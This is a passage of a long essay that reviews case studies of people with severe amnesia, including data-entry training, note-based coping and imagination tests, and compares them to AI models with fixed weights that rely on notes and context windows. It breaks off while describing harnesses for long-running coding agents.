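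She then practised entering cards without the sentences, in 16 sessions of one to two hours. Over 2,440 cards, her time fell from about 63 seconds a card to 14. Experienced clerks at the company took 10 to 15 seconds. She made one or two typing errors per hundred cards. A break of about two and a half weeks didn't slow her. When the researchers added new keyboard steps partway through, her time rose from about 33 seconds to 60, and she needed roughly 200 more cards to regain her earlier speed.

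H.D. then did the job at the company for two or three mornings a month, with no training in between. One of the researchers sat beside her to time her and help with problems. On the first screen of 20 cards she averaged 27 seconds a card, partly because the zero was one key further to the right than on the laboratory keyboard. By the third day she had adapted and was averaging 13 seconds, and by the fourth month about 10.

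She had more lasting trouble with some keys. The office keyboard had function keys that the laboratory machine lacked, and she needed them 17 times during her first three days. She soon learned to use the key that unlocked the keyboard, but after three months she still needed help with three functions that came up only one to four times in each monthly session. The researchers wrote extra vanishing-cue lessons about these keys. In the fourth month she worked without any help, although she needed only one of the newly taught functions. In the fifth month no researcher was present, and she asked her supervisor only two questions, both sensible.

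### Eleven kinds of document

The company next wanted H.D. to enter data from 11 other kinds of document, including invoices, orders, payments and shipping tickets. *Extending the Limits of Complex Learning in Organic Amnesia* (Glisky and Schacter, 1989) puts the new material at more than 250 facts and rules. Some rules depended on others. For example, the document number on an order was usually the invoice number. If there was no invoice number, it was the order number, and if there were two order numbers, it was the company's own. Even identifying the type of document could be difficult, because one with "invoice" in the top right corner might be an invoice, a shipping ticket, a payment or an order.

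The researchers broke the job into small parts, taught each one separately, and then joined them. H.D. started with 50 sentences about how to tell the documents apart. On her first attempt she needed 87 hints and 80 minutes. After nine sessions she could complete all the sentences correctly in about 20 minutes and sort 16 of 17 sample documents. She spent another three months using 40 sample documents to learn where to find each piece of information and where to enter it. The researchers then tested her on 240 new documents. She made few errors even on the first day, so she had learned rules that she could apply beyond the samples.

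At the company, she worked on these documents for about three hours a day, and a researcher stayed with her for the first five weeks.

| Week at work | Documents entered | Errors | Average seconds per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 979 | 60 | 48.6 |
| 2 | 957 | 43 | 39.3 |
| 3 | 1,031 | 39 | 37.3 |
| 4 | 1,370 | 20 | 25.9 |
| 5 | 1,671 | 16 | 23.6 |

Her error rate fell from about six per hundred documents to one. A month later, working without help, she entered 1,790 documents in a week. The company then employed her full time.

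These figures don't fully cover the hardest documents. Some didn't fit any rule H.D. had learned, and often the researcher didn't know what to do with them either and stopped the clock to ask a supervisor. When it became clear that such cases would keep turning up, the researchers gave H.D. a tray for documents she couldn't handle. They had to remind her to use it for several days, but after two or three weeks she used it without prompting. This was a useful skill because it required her to recognize when a document was beyond her. Glisky and Schacter don't say how many documents went into the tray, so it is hard to tell how much of the job she left to others.

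Her speed is also harder to judge than it was with the meter cards. The researchers had no figures for experienced clerks on these documents, so they set their own target of 20 to 25 seconds.

### Doing the job without being able to describe it

H.D. could say very little about her work. During training, she told people that she was learning to do something on a computer, and her husband noticed that she was embarrassed when friends asked for details. When a colleague asked at lunch which department she worked in, she could say only that she was doing a job on a computer. Molaison could not describe his job either, but for H.D. there are measurements of speed and accuracy.

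She seems to have learned more than habits, though. By the end of her training on the 11 kinds of document, she could name all of them from memory. Such free recall normally depends on the memory system that amnesia damages. Glisky and Schacter think she probably learned using both the abilities she had kept and what remained of the damaged system.

### Hyperspecific learning

The patients who learned to program could use a command when the instruction was in the familiar words, but often didn't know which command to give when the researchers reworded it. They also struggled with open-ended questions about what they had learned. Healthy people who took the same lessons had no particular trouble with either. Glisky and Schacter call the patients' kind of learning hyperspecific, and the term also fits what Molaison learned on the shortest maze.

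H.D. had a similar problem with a microfilming job, which the researchers taught her during a break in her training on the 11 kinds of document. In the laboratory, she learned about the machine from labelled photographs and 45 incomplete sentences, all of which she could eventually complete without hints. At the company, the same machine seemed unfamiliar to her. She then learned the job quickly by doing it, and within six days was filming about 2,500 records a day, which the company thought more than satisfactory.

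The patient E.P., a more extreme example, had large lesions in and around the hippocampus on both sides and no detectable declarative memory. Over 12 weeks, researchers repeatedly showed him three-word sentences such as "venom caused fever." He slowly got better at supplying the last word, but he did poorly when they replaced the middle word with a synonym. He was also no more confident about his right answers than his wrong ones. In another experiment, he gradually learned which object to choose in each of eight pairs, even though he could not describe the task or the objects at the start of any session. When the researchers changed the task's format, his performance collapsed.

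H.D.'s learning was more flexible than E.P.'s, since she could apply her rules to documents she had never seen. She was slower with unfamiliar documents at first, but healthy clerks might have been too, and the researchers had no comparison group. More practice may also make such learning less rigid. Six other people with memory problems, who learned the names of business documents from definitions, coped better with reworded definitions after more training, which the researchers had not expected. But practice did not always solve the problem. Glisky's *Acquisition and Transfer of Word Processing Skill by an Amnesic Patient* describes a man who learned to use a word processor and used it by himself at home, but still could not produce what he had learned when the cues changed.

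### What the training cost

Training for the meter cards took about 11 hours of completing sentences and another 16 to 32 hours of practice, plus some sessions on error messages. For the 11 kinds of document, Glisky and Schacter describe hundreds of hours of training over several months. These hours do not include the time the researchers spent working out the rules, writing the lessons and adapting a computer to imitate the company's system.

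No healthy person took the same training, so it is hard to tell how much of the drill was due to H.D.'s amnesia. The researchers did not train a healthy person for comparison because the company's documents were confidential and few people would have shared her background. She could already type well, knew the company, and had learned some computing in their earlier studies. They expected a healthy person to learn the job faster, as healthy people had learned faster in those studies.

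H.D. is also only one patient, and the researchers chose work that suited her. They avoided jobs that required solving problems or using knowledge flexibly, and they taught her every step directly because they assumed she could not work out any for herself. Her success therefore doesn't show that an amnesic person could learn to be an accountant, for instance, with long enough training. The researchers say they had found no limit to how much amnesic people could learn, but learning more facts of the same kind is different from learning to deal with unfamiliar problems.

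### A human counterpart to fine-tuning

H.D. could not have done these jobs without lasting learning. She kept her speed with the meter cards from one month to the next without training in between. After five months away from the 11 kinds of document, she could still name them all from memory and needed only five letter hints to complete the 50 sentences about them. Whatever training changed in her brain lasted for months, even though she could say little about what she had learned.

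Her case is therefore closer to fine-tuning a model on a narrow task than to using one whose weights stay fixed. In fine-tuning, people train a finished model further on examples they have prepared. Similarly, other people decided what H.D. needed to know, gave her the material in small pieces, and let her repeat it until she rarely made mistakes. When she could not manage the extra function keys, they wrote new lessons, much as a developer might add training examples for a case a model keeps getting wrong.

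H.D.'s learning also differed from a model's training. She learned the microfilming job during those five months without losing what she knew about the documents, so she showed no sign of catastrophic forgetting. She also needed far fewer examples than training a model from scratch takes, but that comparison is not very informative, because she already understood English, could type and was used to office work. A model that is fine-tuned also starts with a lot of knowledge.

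A severely amnesic woman was able to hold a full-time office job because she had learned the work and retained it, so her case doesn't show that lasting learning is unnecessary. She needed months of training even for data entry, but that doesn't mean a system with fixed weights has little chance of doing more demanding work, because a model can keep the instructions in its context window. The lessons on the 11 kinds of document contained 225 sentences, which would take up roughly 1 percent of a million-token window.

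H.D. could not hold 225 sentences in mind, so she learned them. She might instead have managed with a printed list of the rules beside the keyboard, as some amnesic people do with notebooks and reminders. That would have been a better test of what is possible without lasting learning, but Glisky and Schacter don't report trying it.

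## Work and daily life with written notes: Angie, J.C. and patient 1846

An American woman whom researchers call Angie managed projects for an educational testing company, although she could not have told a visitor what the projects were. She had been severely amnesic since a car crash in 1985. *Successful life outcome and management of real-world memory demands* (Duff, Wszalek and colleagues, 2008) gives her IQ as 126, roughly in the top 4 percent, and her general memory score as 49, more than three standard deviations below average. Unlike H.D., who had learned her clerical work through months of drill, Angie kept most of what she needed on paper.

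### Angie: running a meeting from notes

Much of what is known about Angie's working life comes from Neal Cohen, a neuroscientist who studied her, whose account Lemonick reports in *Forgotten, but Not Gone*. Angie was 29, a special education teacher working on a PhD, when she had a severe allergic reaction to a flu jab while driving and hit a telephone pole. She got no treatment for her amnesia and eventually lost her job, her fiancé and her friends. She then moved to a new town, went back to graduate school, married a man with three children and helped raise them. She started the job at the testing company after this, so she can't have learned it before her injury.

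In staff meetings, Angie had her subordinates report one at a time on their projects. She took notes while each person talked, then repeated back what they had said. This gave her a written record of every project and gave each speaker a chance to correct her before she forgot the conversation. Her staff thought she was an open manager who liked to acknowledge their ideas.

Between meetings she relied on colour-coded folders, long notes of her own thoughts and a heavily annotated calendar. She recorded things in more than one place, presumably so that she wouldn't miss a deadline if she overlooked one note. She didn't know her own salary and could not tell the researchers her colleagues' names. Lemonick doesn't explain how she got by without knowing the names.

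Besides using notes, she kept her life as orderly as she could and learned some things by repetition. For example, she practised driving from home to the supermarket and from home to the children's schools until she could do both. But she could not get from the supermarket to a school, and if she met a detour she had to turn round and go home. She had also learned to be wary of one colleague who, she said, would "stab you in the back," though she had no idea how she had come to think so.

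She was also socially skilled, and determined to keep anyone at work from finding out how bad her memory was. Duff and Kurczek (2011), in *Effects of hippocampal amnesia on discourse following traumatic brain injury*, call her ability to hide it particularly striking. If her colleagues didn't know, they probably weren't making special allowances for her, so her job is better evidence than a sheltered post would be.

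Her staff still remembered a lot for her. Each knew the history of a project and brought her an up-to-date account of it, so her notes only had to last until the next meeting. An engineer working alone on one difficult design for a year would have nobody to ask. Her job was also close to what she had studied and taught before the crash, so she may have needed less new knowledge than an outsider.

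Cohen says she did the job successfully, but there are no figures for the quality of her work as there are for H.D.'s speed and errors. She found keeping up appearances exhausting, and she eventually retired early and stopped taking part in research.

### Help from relatives: J.C., patient 1846 and A.V.

J.C. was 20 when a blood vessel burst in his brain. When he entered rehabilitation, staff described him as unable to remember anything from one minute to the next. He later built an elaborate system of memory aids and co-wrote a paper about it, *Coping with amnesia* (Wilson, J.C. and Hughes, 1997). The paper's history is based on notes that he, his aunt and his psychologist kept over ten years.

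The system included alarms as well as written records, because a record is useless if its owner doesn't open it at the right time. J.C. ran the system himself from day to day. *Collaborating to Remember*, a study of families living with amnesia by Wu, Birnholtz and colleagues, reports that his family helped him refine it. He was still changing it after ten years. So even a bright young man with a psychologist and a helpful family did not have a finished system after a few months of rehabilitation, and he needed some way of noticing which parts had failed.

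Patient 1846 depended more on other people. She became amnesic at 30, after a prolonged epileptic seizure that starved her brain of oxygen. Scans showed that her hippocampus had shrunk on both sides about as much as in other well-known amnesic patients, and tests over 18 years found no recovery. Yet at 48 she was living a full and mostly independent life. The researchers who studied her credit much of this to a large network of family and friends, and they call her outcome rare and unlikely. Her case is evidence that people with severe amnesia can live outside an institution, but it is less informative than Angie's about what notes can do, because relatives who know a person's life can supply facts that nobody thought to write down.

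A more recent patient, A.V., had help from both a machine and a relative. When he was 20, a herpes infection destroyed almost all of his hippocampus and the tissue around it. Afterwards his IQ was 115, and his delayed memory score was 42. On several tests he could recall nothing after 20 to 30 minutes. Yet by his late twenties he lived alone, drove himself and worked about 30 hours a week at two jobs, on a landscaping and cleaning crew and in catering.

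Researchers recorded J.C.'s smartphone use for 100 days. He checked his phone 103 times a day on average. He opened his calendar about 84 times a day and his text messages about as often, and most of the messages were to or from his mother, who lived a block away. The calendar alerted him before each commitment, and he also used it as a diary and to leave notes for himself. His mother went through the schedule with him to catch mistakes and clashes. She also handled important business and safety matters, and made sure there was healthy food in the fridge.

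A.V. had liked computers since childhood and needed no formal training to use the phone. The researchers compared him with other patients who had similar damage, none of whom lived alone or held a job, and concluded that his skill with digital technology explained the difference. That may be right, but the comparison group was a handful of people, most of them injured before smartphones existed, and they differed from him in other ways. He remembered his life before the illness unusually well. His mother had trained as a health professional, and he had needed constant supervision in the early years. His case suggests that a better tool for keeping and delivering notes can make a large difference to someone whose memory has not improved, though his jobs demanded less than Angie's.

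### Teaching somebody to look

Angie and A.V. worked out their methods largely without formal training, but most people with severe amnesia need someone to teach them. *Comprehensive Program of External Cuing to Enhance Procedural Memory*, by Kime, Lamb and Wilson, describes teaching a 24-year-old woman who had been amnesic for about 18 months when she came to their day hospital in Phoenix, Arizona. After two weeks there, she still couldn't find the toilets.

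The staff gave her a datebook and a watch that chimed every hour to remind her to check the datebook. It had a page for each day, maps of the hospital and her apartment complex, instructions for the watch, and a section on each therapy session listing its purpose and who ran it. Therapists gave her messages to carry to one another to give her a reason to use the datebook. They also wrote out the steps of almost every task she faced, watched her try to follow them, and added detail wherever she got stuck.

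She disliked the chime and was embarrassed to carry the book in public. In the first three weeks she checked it after 47.6 percent of the chimes, even with a lot of prompting from staff and family. It took her 64 days to manage a whole week without missing one. She was still checking it after every chime when the researchers followed up 4, 7 and 13 months after she left.

Those last figures are less reliable than they look, because she kept the record herself after the first 33 days. But her results on another test support them. The researchers asked her to carry out several tasks at set points, using any method to remember them. She scored 40 percent the first time, when she took no notes, 80 percent 40 days later with incomplete notes, and 90 percent when she left, by which time she was taking notes and checking them without being told to. Her scores on ordinary memory tests had hardly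 changed.

She also found new uses for what she had learned. After leaving the programme, she stopped using her monthly calendar for several months, then took it up again without prompting from staff or family and used it more and more. She sent her occupational therapist a birthday card in each of the next two years.

Kime and colleagues think she could do all this because her procedural memory was intact. She practised checking the datebook until it became a habit, much as H.D. practised entering meter cards. A person who lives by notes differs from an AI system with fixed weights and a file of notes, because the habit of using the notes is itself lasting learning. This woman took two months to form the habit, practising daily with a hospital team that met four times a week.

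The clinicians Sohlberg and Mateer had already published a three-stage method for such training in 1989. A patient first learns what each section of a memory notebook is for, then practises in role-play when to use it, and finally uses it in ordinary life. Kime and colleagues, however, quote Jennett and Lincoln, who judged the benefits of such training minimal compared with the effort. Kime and colleagues also cite a review which found that gains from rehabilitation seldom lasted. The woman in Phoenix is a good counterexample, but she is one patient. Gopi, Wilding and Madan (2022), in *Memory rehabilitation*, still conclude that memory aids need intensive training to work well.

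Reminder devices make some of that training unnecessary. With NeuroPage, a carer types messages and times into a computer, and a pager delivers each message to the patient when it is due. The patient doesn't have to remember to look, or even that there is anything to look for. A systematic review of technology for people with brain injury, stroke or degenerative disease found good evidence that devices of this type help people carry out what they intended to do. But somebody has to know in advance what the message should be and when it will matter. That is easy for a reminder to take a pill at eight o'clock, but much harder for the reason a client turned down the first draft of a contract, which may become relevant at any time or never.

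### What usually happens

Few people with severe memory loss do as well as Angie. One follow-up study reassessed 43 of 54 people 5 to 10 years after they had left rehabilitation. Seven of the others had died. Most of the 43 were living outside institutions, and 15, about a third, had paid work. Only four had jobs similar to the ones they had before, and two of those four worked part-time.

Most of these people had learned to use memory aids and other coping strategies, so these were evidently not enough to return most of them to their old occupations. It is hard to tell how much the aids contributed to the 15 jobs, because memory had improved in just under a third of the group, and some of the people in work may have been among them. Memory disorders classed as severe also vary considerably, and many of the 43 may have been less impaired than Angie.

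Wilson and Watson (1996), in *A practical framework for understanding compensatory behaviour*, found in long-term follow-up data that age, the severity of the memory loss and other cognitive problems predicted independence and the use of aids. The role of other cognitive problems fits the cases of Angie and A.V., who both had high IQs and few problems apart from memory. People with Korsakoff's syndrome, the amnesia that usually follows long alcoholism, often plan badly and show poor judgement too. Oudman, Nijboer and colleagues (2015), in *Procedural Learning and Memory Rehabilitation in Korsakoff's Syndrome*, report that many need lifelong care.

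Many people who could use memory aids don't. *Factors influencing the uptake of memory compensations following acquired brain injury* (Baldwin, 2012) notes that people often don't adopt them readily. *Who makes good use of memory aids?* (Evans, Wilson and colleagues, 2003), an early survey, found little use of electronic aids. About ten years later, Jamieson, Cullen and colleagues surveyed 81 people with brain injuries and memory problems. Those most likely to use technology had used it before their injury or already used other kinds of aid, and age also made a difference. These findings are consistent with A.V.'s history.

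The work also tends to fall on somebody else. Wu and colleagues spent about 121 hours in 2005 and 2006 watching ten families in which a man had amnesia. All the men had learned or were learning to use a handheld computer at a specialist clinic in Toronto. Their relatives still reminded them of things all day, copied appointments from one calendar to another and checked that messages had got through. In four of the families the main carer had given up a full-time job. Two of the wives divorced their husbands some years after the injury, though Wu and colleagues did not ask why.

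The published successes are a poor guide to how well amnesic patients do on average. Duff and colleagues wrote about Angie because they knew of no other case like hers, and much the same is true of patient 1846. A patient who owned a notebook but forgot to open it would probably not be written up. One well-described case is enough to show that someone with almost no new declarative memory can hold a skilled job. But patients whom researchers select for doing surprisingly well are probably unusual in other ways, as Angie was in her intelligence, and those traits may explain their success as much as the notes do.

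The rarity of cases like Angie's matters less for AI than it does for people. Nobody else benefited when Angie perfected her methods, but if a developer finds a way of keeping notes that works, every copy of the model can use it the next day. So the relevant question for AI is what Angie could do that most amnesic people can't, and whether a model could do it too.

### Knowing that one forgets

Angie knew exactly what was wrong with her. Duff and colleagues consider this insight, which many amnesic people lack, one of the remarkable things about her. Lonni Sue Johnson, the illustrator, told Lemonick more than once that her memory was pretty good. Donald, one of the men in Toronto, thought his had always been bad and hadn't changed. People who don't realize that their memory has worsened have little reason to write anything down.

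Insight may not be strictly necessary. Johnson carries a printed schedule everywhere, looks at it several times an hour, ticks things off and adds new ones, without admitting that she has a problem. But she can't live independently, and the schedule mostly lists meals and doctors' visits. Following a list written largely by other people takes less understanding than deciding what to put on it.

A model should have an advantage over Angie, because its developer can tell it at the start of every session that it will remember nothing afterwards and where its notes are. Angie had to remember both things herself for more than 20 years. It is not clear how she did, given how little else she retained, though the sticky notes all over her house must have reminded her every day.

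### Remembering to look

Headway's *The impact of memory loss on people with brain injury* points out that using diaries and phones successfully takes memory. The British charity suggests that people with very severe problems may do better if somebody reorganises their surroundings instead. The woman in Phoenix needed an hourly chime and two months of practice. Charles, another of the men in Toronto, wrote plenty of notes on his handheld computer but did not read them regularly, even though his wife often suggested it.

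The harness can solve the simplest form of this problem by automatically loading a file into the context window at the start of each session. A model can also keep far more of its notes in view at once than Angie could, so in this respect her achievements probably understate what a system with notes could do.

Notes are harder to use when they run to thousands of pages, too many to load, and the relevant one is about a mistake made in a different project two years ago. A colleague with a normal memory might think of it unprompted because something about the new problem seemed familiar. A person or model without that memory has to suspect that such a note exists before searching for it.

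### Judging what to write

Angie repeated back what she had heard, which helped her take accurate notes, but she still had to decide what to write down. Charles's wife complained that he recorded "lots of useless things," such as how often the dog had relieved itself on a walk. The detail may have put him off reading his notes. Eric's doctor needed to know about his seizures, but Eric made no notes when he felt unwell and his wife was not always there to make them for him, so the information was lost.

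Mark did better. While his wife parked the car outside a bank, he foresaw that in ten minutes he would not know how he had got there or how he was getting home. He wrote on his handheld computer that she was waiting for him outside, and went in alone. On another day he left a lawyer's office without his daughter and wandered into the room next door. When she found him, he said he had forgotten she was with him. Writing a useful note depends on predicting what one will soon forget, and even someone who is good at this will not do it every time.

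An accurate note can also fail because it leaves out a detail. Tessa, whose husband John had amnesia, was updating the family's calendars when she found a note on the fridge about a visit from a health worker at four o'clock on Wednesday. She couldn't tell which Wednesday it meant. She asked John, who thought it was the coming one but wasn't sure. The writer had known the date and saw no need to include it. A person with a normal memory can often fill in a gap like this, but someone with amnesia has only the written note to rely on.

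A model's developer can do less to supply this skill from outside than the other two. The harness can open a file on schedule, but it can't predict which abandoned approaches will look attractive again next month, or identify which reasons for abandoning them should be recorded. The therapists in Phoenix found the gaps in their written instructions by watching their patient try to follow them. Developers could test an AI agent's notes the same way, by giving them to a fresh copy of the model and seeing where it goes wrong.

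## Whether amnesic people can imagine and create

Angie could look up in her notes what her staff had said last week, but the notes would have been much less useful if her injury had also stopped her having new ideas, which scientific work especially depends on. When asked in 1992 what he would do the next day, Henry Molaison answered "whatever is beneficial." *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future*, a review of this research, reports that Corkin thought he had "no database to consult" on such questions. Two other early patients, K.C. and D.B., could not picture their own futures either, but their brain damage was too widespread for researchers to tell which part was responsible.

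### Imagining a beach

The first formal test was *Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2007), which compared five men whose damage seemed to be limited to the hippocampus with ten healthy men of similar age, education and verbal IQ. An examiner read each man ten prompts for scenes to imagine. Seven described ordinary settings, such as a pub, a market or a tropical beach, and three concerned his own future, such as the coming weekend. He had to describe each scene in as much detail as he could, without using a real memory. The examiner could ask what else he saw, but could not suggest anything he had not already mentioned.

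The researchers divided each description into statements and counted those about where things were, which things were there, what they looked or felt like, and what people thought or did. They also used the man's own ratings of how vivid the scene was and how strongly he felt present in it, and a scorer's judgement of its quality. To measure whether the scene held together, they asked him to choose from 12 statements the ones that fitted what he had imagined. He gained a point for each statement like "I could see the whole scene in my mind's eye" and lost one for each like "It was a collection of separate images."

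On the combined scale, from 0 to 60, the patients averaged 27.5 and the healthy men 45.1. The patients mentioned things that suited each setting, but fewer than the healthy men did, and their scenes were fragmented. Yet they rated the task no harder than the healthy men did, and felt just as present in what they imagined.

The patients probably weren't just forgetting what they had already said. They had a card with the prompt in front of them, the examiner checked that they remembered the task and their own descriptions, and they didn't repeat themselves. To check whether the patients lacked material to work with, the researchers gave one of them photographs of relevant objects, a sound and a smell, but his scores did not improve. One weakness is that the main scorer knew which men were patients, but a second scorer who didn't know gave similar scores to the two men whose descriptions they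 both assessed.

### P01 and Jon

One of the five, P01, did as well as the best of the healthy men. He had been an industrial biochemist until an infection damaged his brain at 34. He had lost nearly half the volume of his hippocampus on each side and had almost no reliable memories of his own life. In *Imagining fictitious and future experiences*, Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis (2010) gave the same test to a man with similar damage to see whether P01's result was a fluke.

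That man, Jon, was 28. He was born 14 weeks early and had severe trouble breathing in his first weeks. People had noticed problems with his memory by the time he was five. He has developmental amnesia, which follows damage to the hippocampus early in life. He forgets where things are kept and what he has just watched on television, and usually cannot describe in detail what he did earlier in the day.

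| | Overall richness (0 to 60) | Coherence of the scene (−6 to +6) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten healthy men, average | 45.1 | 3.7 |
| Five men injured as adults, average (including P01) | 27.5 | 0.1 |
| P03, one of the five, close to Jon in age and IQ | 20.3 | −1.3 |
| Jon | 42.8 | 3.1 |

P01 said that an imagined scene came to him in an instant and that he could move around in it, but Jon said he found it hard to visualise anything. Jon began with a starting point and filled in the details, a method he had taught himself over many years. His good score may reflect this method. He described what things looked or felt like less fully than the healthy men did, which fits that explanation.

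Maguire and colleagues suggest that both men did well because part of the hippocampus still worked. Scans had shown activity in what remained of it when P01 learned new facts and when Jon recalled the few events he could remember. But nobody had scanned either man while imagining a scene, so this explanation is a guess. Results for another patient with developmental amnesia, H.C., conflict. Kwan and others found that H.C. had trouble imagining the future, but *Patient HC with developmental amnesia can construct future scenarios* reports a later test in which H.C. could do it.

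P01 and Jon show that someone can have severe amnesia for events and still imagine a coherent scene. But both could learn new facts, so neither lacked lasting learning entirely.

### Squire's competing results

The memory researcher Larry Squire doubts that building a scene in the mind requires the hippocampus. In *Preserved capacity for scene construction and shifts in perspective after hippocampal lesions* (Squire, 2018), people looked down on a scene of walls and towers, then saw a scene from ground level and judged whether it was the same one. Patients with hippocampal damage did about as well as healthy people, however many walls and towers there were. A patient with larger damage did worse, perhaps because the damage extended into or near the neighbouring parahippocampal cortex. *Sparing of spatial mental imagery in patients with hippocampal lesions* likewise reports that patients performed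 normally on four imagery tasks that needed little learning or memory.

Undetected damage outside the hippocampus could explain the disagreement. Hassabis and colleagues found no such damage on their patients' scans but acknowledge that a scan can't show for certain which tissue still works. How much of the hippocampus survived might also matter, as it may have for P01 and Jon.

In Johnson's *Deconstructing brain systems involved in memory and spatial skills*, Squire adds that patients complain about losing their memory, not their spatial skills. This is not very convincing, because Jon has trouble finding his way around, and several of the men in the 2007 experiment said fragmented images were part of their general memory problem.

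The difference between the tasks seems a better explanation. It is much easier to recognise a scene from a new angle, using what is on the screen, than to make one up from a sentence. Squire's 2018 experiment is good evidence that patients can handle spatial layouts, but no one in it had to invent anything.

### Uses for a cardboard box

Melissa Duff, who had studied Angie, and four colleagues gave amnesic people the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, which many schools and researchers use. *Cognitive Neuroscience Methodologies Provide Insight into Medial Temporal Lobe Contributions to Perception* (Rubin, 2013) describes the experiment. Five patients and ten healthy people spent five to ten minutes on each task. In the verbal part, they listed, for example, ways to improve a toy or the consequences of clouds having strings attached. In the drawing part, they turned incomplete shapes into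 pictures and titled them. The instructions and materials stayed in view throughout, and the test's publisher scored the answers.

The patients averaged 57 on the verbal part and 75 on the drawing part, while the healthy people averaged 102 on both. Compared with the American population, the patients were at about the 3rd percentile for the verbal part and the 13th for drawing. One patient thought of two uses for cardboard boxes: recycling them and making a fort. A healthy person of similar age and education thought of 26, including a suit of armour. Given an oval to build a picture around, one healthy person drew a golf course with Tiger Woods and his caddy, and another drew a giant tick that carried paying passengers over a city.

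Patient 1846, the woman who lived mostly independently with help from family and friends, made the oval into an egg and drew a chicken above it. She still had the highest score of the five patients on both the drawing and verbal parts. Her drawing score was at the 42nd percentile, not far below average, but her verbal score was at the 7th.

These results are striking because the tests demand so little memory, but they don't fully isolate the role of the hippocampus. Two of the five patients also had damage outside it. Three scored very low on a standard test that involves listing words beginning with a given letter, so some of the difference may come from trouble producing answers of any kind. Rubin points out that patient 1846 was one of those three but did best on the creativity tests, which makes this less likely to be the whole explanation.

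The Torrance tests also measure only part of what an inventor needs. According to *Factor structure of intelligence and divergent thinking subtests*, they measure divergent thinking, the ability to produce many varied ideas in response to a prompt. In a study that followed people for 50 years, scores correlated at 0.20 to 0.29 with later achievement, so they accounted for only about 4 to 8 percent of the variation in it. Lonni Sue Johnson kept making recognisable art after her illness, which a box test could not have predicted.

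### Learning to forecast from feedback

Inventors also have to learn from what happens when they try something. In *Impaired spatial and non-spatial configural learning in patients with hippocampal pathology*, Kumaran, Hassabis and colleagues (2007) gave four amnesic men, including Jon and the biochemist, a weather-forecasting game. On each try, the player saw two shapes, predicted sun or rain, and then saw the right answer. Each of the eight patterns always led to the same weather. For example, a triangle on the left might mean sun whatever shape was beside it, while a square meant sun with a star and rain with an ellipse. A player who attended to only one shape or one position could get at most 75 percent right. Players had up to 350 tries, in blocks of 50, and solved the game by getting 47 right in one block.

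The patients did worse than six healthy men, both when the position of a shape mattered and when the pairing of shapes did. They still learned something, and could afterwards describe rules that matched how they had played. But they did badly on more general questions, such as how often a square on the left meant sun whatever was in the centre. Their knowledge seems to have been tied to the particular patterns they had seen, rather like the hyperspecific learning of the patients who had learned to program.

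The patients failed to build up experience during a task that lasted well under an hour, and this would matter in any job where people learn by trial and error. As with Molaison's mazes, we can infer less from this about a model, which could read a record of all 350 tries before each prediction. The patients might have solved the game in a few dozen tries if they had been allowed to keep a written table of patterns and outcomes.

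### What Jon learned at school

Jon went to an ordinary school until he was 18. His IQ is 114, and his reading, grammar and vocabulary are normal. So a child can apparently learn a language and years of school subjects while remembering little of the lessons. Researchers still largely don't know how he does it. He may be learning through what is left of the usual memory system, since half of his hippocampus remains and he can often recognise things he has seen even when he can't recall them.

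Jon resembles a trained language model in that he knows a great deal about the world but can say little about the occasions on which he learned it. However, he kept learning facts throughout school, whereas a model's weights stop changing at release. His education is therefore evidence about how a system might acquire knowledge without a memory for events, but not about what a system could do once it had stopped acquiring knowledge.

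Jon's working life went less well than his education. Kumaran and colleagues report that his memory made it difficult for him to work, and that he had a job as a gardener's assistant. An intelligent man with a normal education would usually have more choice. His general knowledge evidently didn't make up for forgetting where he had put things or what he had done that morning. Someone like him might still be able to do better, since Angie managed projects even though her memory for facts was worse than his. Her case suggests that a good system of notes could supply some of what Jon lacked.

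### Combining ideas or accumulating them

Amnesic people might invent less because the hippocampus itself combines ideas. *The role of the hippocampus in flexible cognition and social behavior* takes this view, and *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus* proposes that the hippocampus generates imagined events as well as recalling real ones. Alternatively, the hippocampus might matter only because it stores experience. An amnesic person could then combine ideas normally, but would have fewer recent ones to combine and couldn't build on what they thought of the day before.

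The low scores on the short tests fit the first explanation better, because the patients had known about beaches and cardboard boxes since childhood and didn't need to remember anything from the day before. People with transient global amnesia, a sudden memory loss that usually passes within a day, offer a useful check because they haven't had time to fall behind on new experience. *Hippocampal contributions to semantic memory retrieval* found that during an attack they had particular trouble with word tasks that required new combinations of what they knew.

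The hippocampus may also help people remember, for a few seconds, how the parts of an object fit together. In an experiment that Rubin describes, people searched a screen for a circle made of three patterned slices, while the circle they had to match stayed in the centre. Patients looked back at it more often than healthy people did, and their eye movements suggested that they forgot the pattern unusually fast. Someone who forgets a pattern this quickly would find it hard to assemble a scene in their mind, even if the scene required no earlier memories.

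Some evidence suggests that amnesia does not cause a general loss of the ability to combine ideas. Mullally and Maguire (2014), in *Counterfactual thinking in patients with amnesia*, asked patients to work out how events might have gone differently. The patients added and recombined elements and changed the order of events about as well as healthy people, with only a subtle difference between the groups. So the damage may affect imagining scenes and loosely guided invention more than reasoning about alternatives. Such reasoning is probably closer to what an engineer or a scientist does for most of the day.

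If the hippocampus combines ideas, the patients' low scores are weak evidence about AI. Freezing a model's weights stops it from storing new experience but doesn't remove its ability to combine what it already knows. The model also keeps the material in its context window intact, so it shouldn't lose track of the parts it is combining, as the patients did. A static-weight system could still be uninventive for other reasons, but the new mathematics that AI models have produced makes a general inability to invent implausible.

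AI systems without lasting learning do share amnesic people's failure to accumulate experience. None of the imagination or creativity tests measured this, because each task took only minutes. A researcher who works on one problem for a year gradually learns which approaches are hopeless and which odd results are worth another look. Without that learning, a person or a model may keep having the same clever idea and spend a week each time rediscovering why it fails.

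One of the four men who played the weather game was about 21 and studying for a PhD when brain inflammation damaged his hippocampus. Three years later his verbal IQ was 116 and his language, perception and planning were normal, but he had had to give up the degree because of his poor memory. His case fits the second explanation, though a loss of imagination could also have contributed. A model with fixed weights would face the same difficulty on a project as long as a PhD, to the extent that its notes left out what it had learned.

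## Software built by AI agents that start each session with no memory

AI agents with fixed weights already complete software projects too large for any context window. They work in sessions, and in each session the agent knows about earlier work only from the files left behind. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares this to a project staffed by engineers working in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. Software is a good place to see how far this approach can go, because engineers have worked hard on the notes passed between sessions and can test the results.

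### One session

Anthropic's method starts with a special session that turns a short request, such as a clone of the office chat program Slack, into files for later sessions to use. According to a talk summary by AI Engineer (2026), these include a list of features, with a flag on each to show whether it passes its tests, a progress file and a script that starts the program. There is also a repository in Git, the tool most developers use to record each change to their code with a short message about it. Every later session then makes one small advance:

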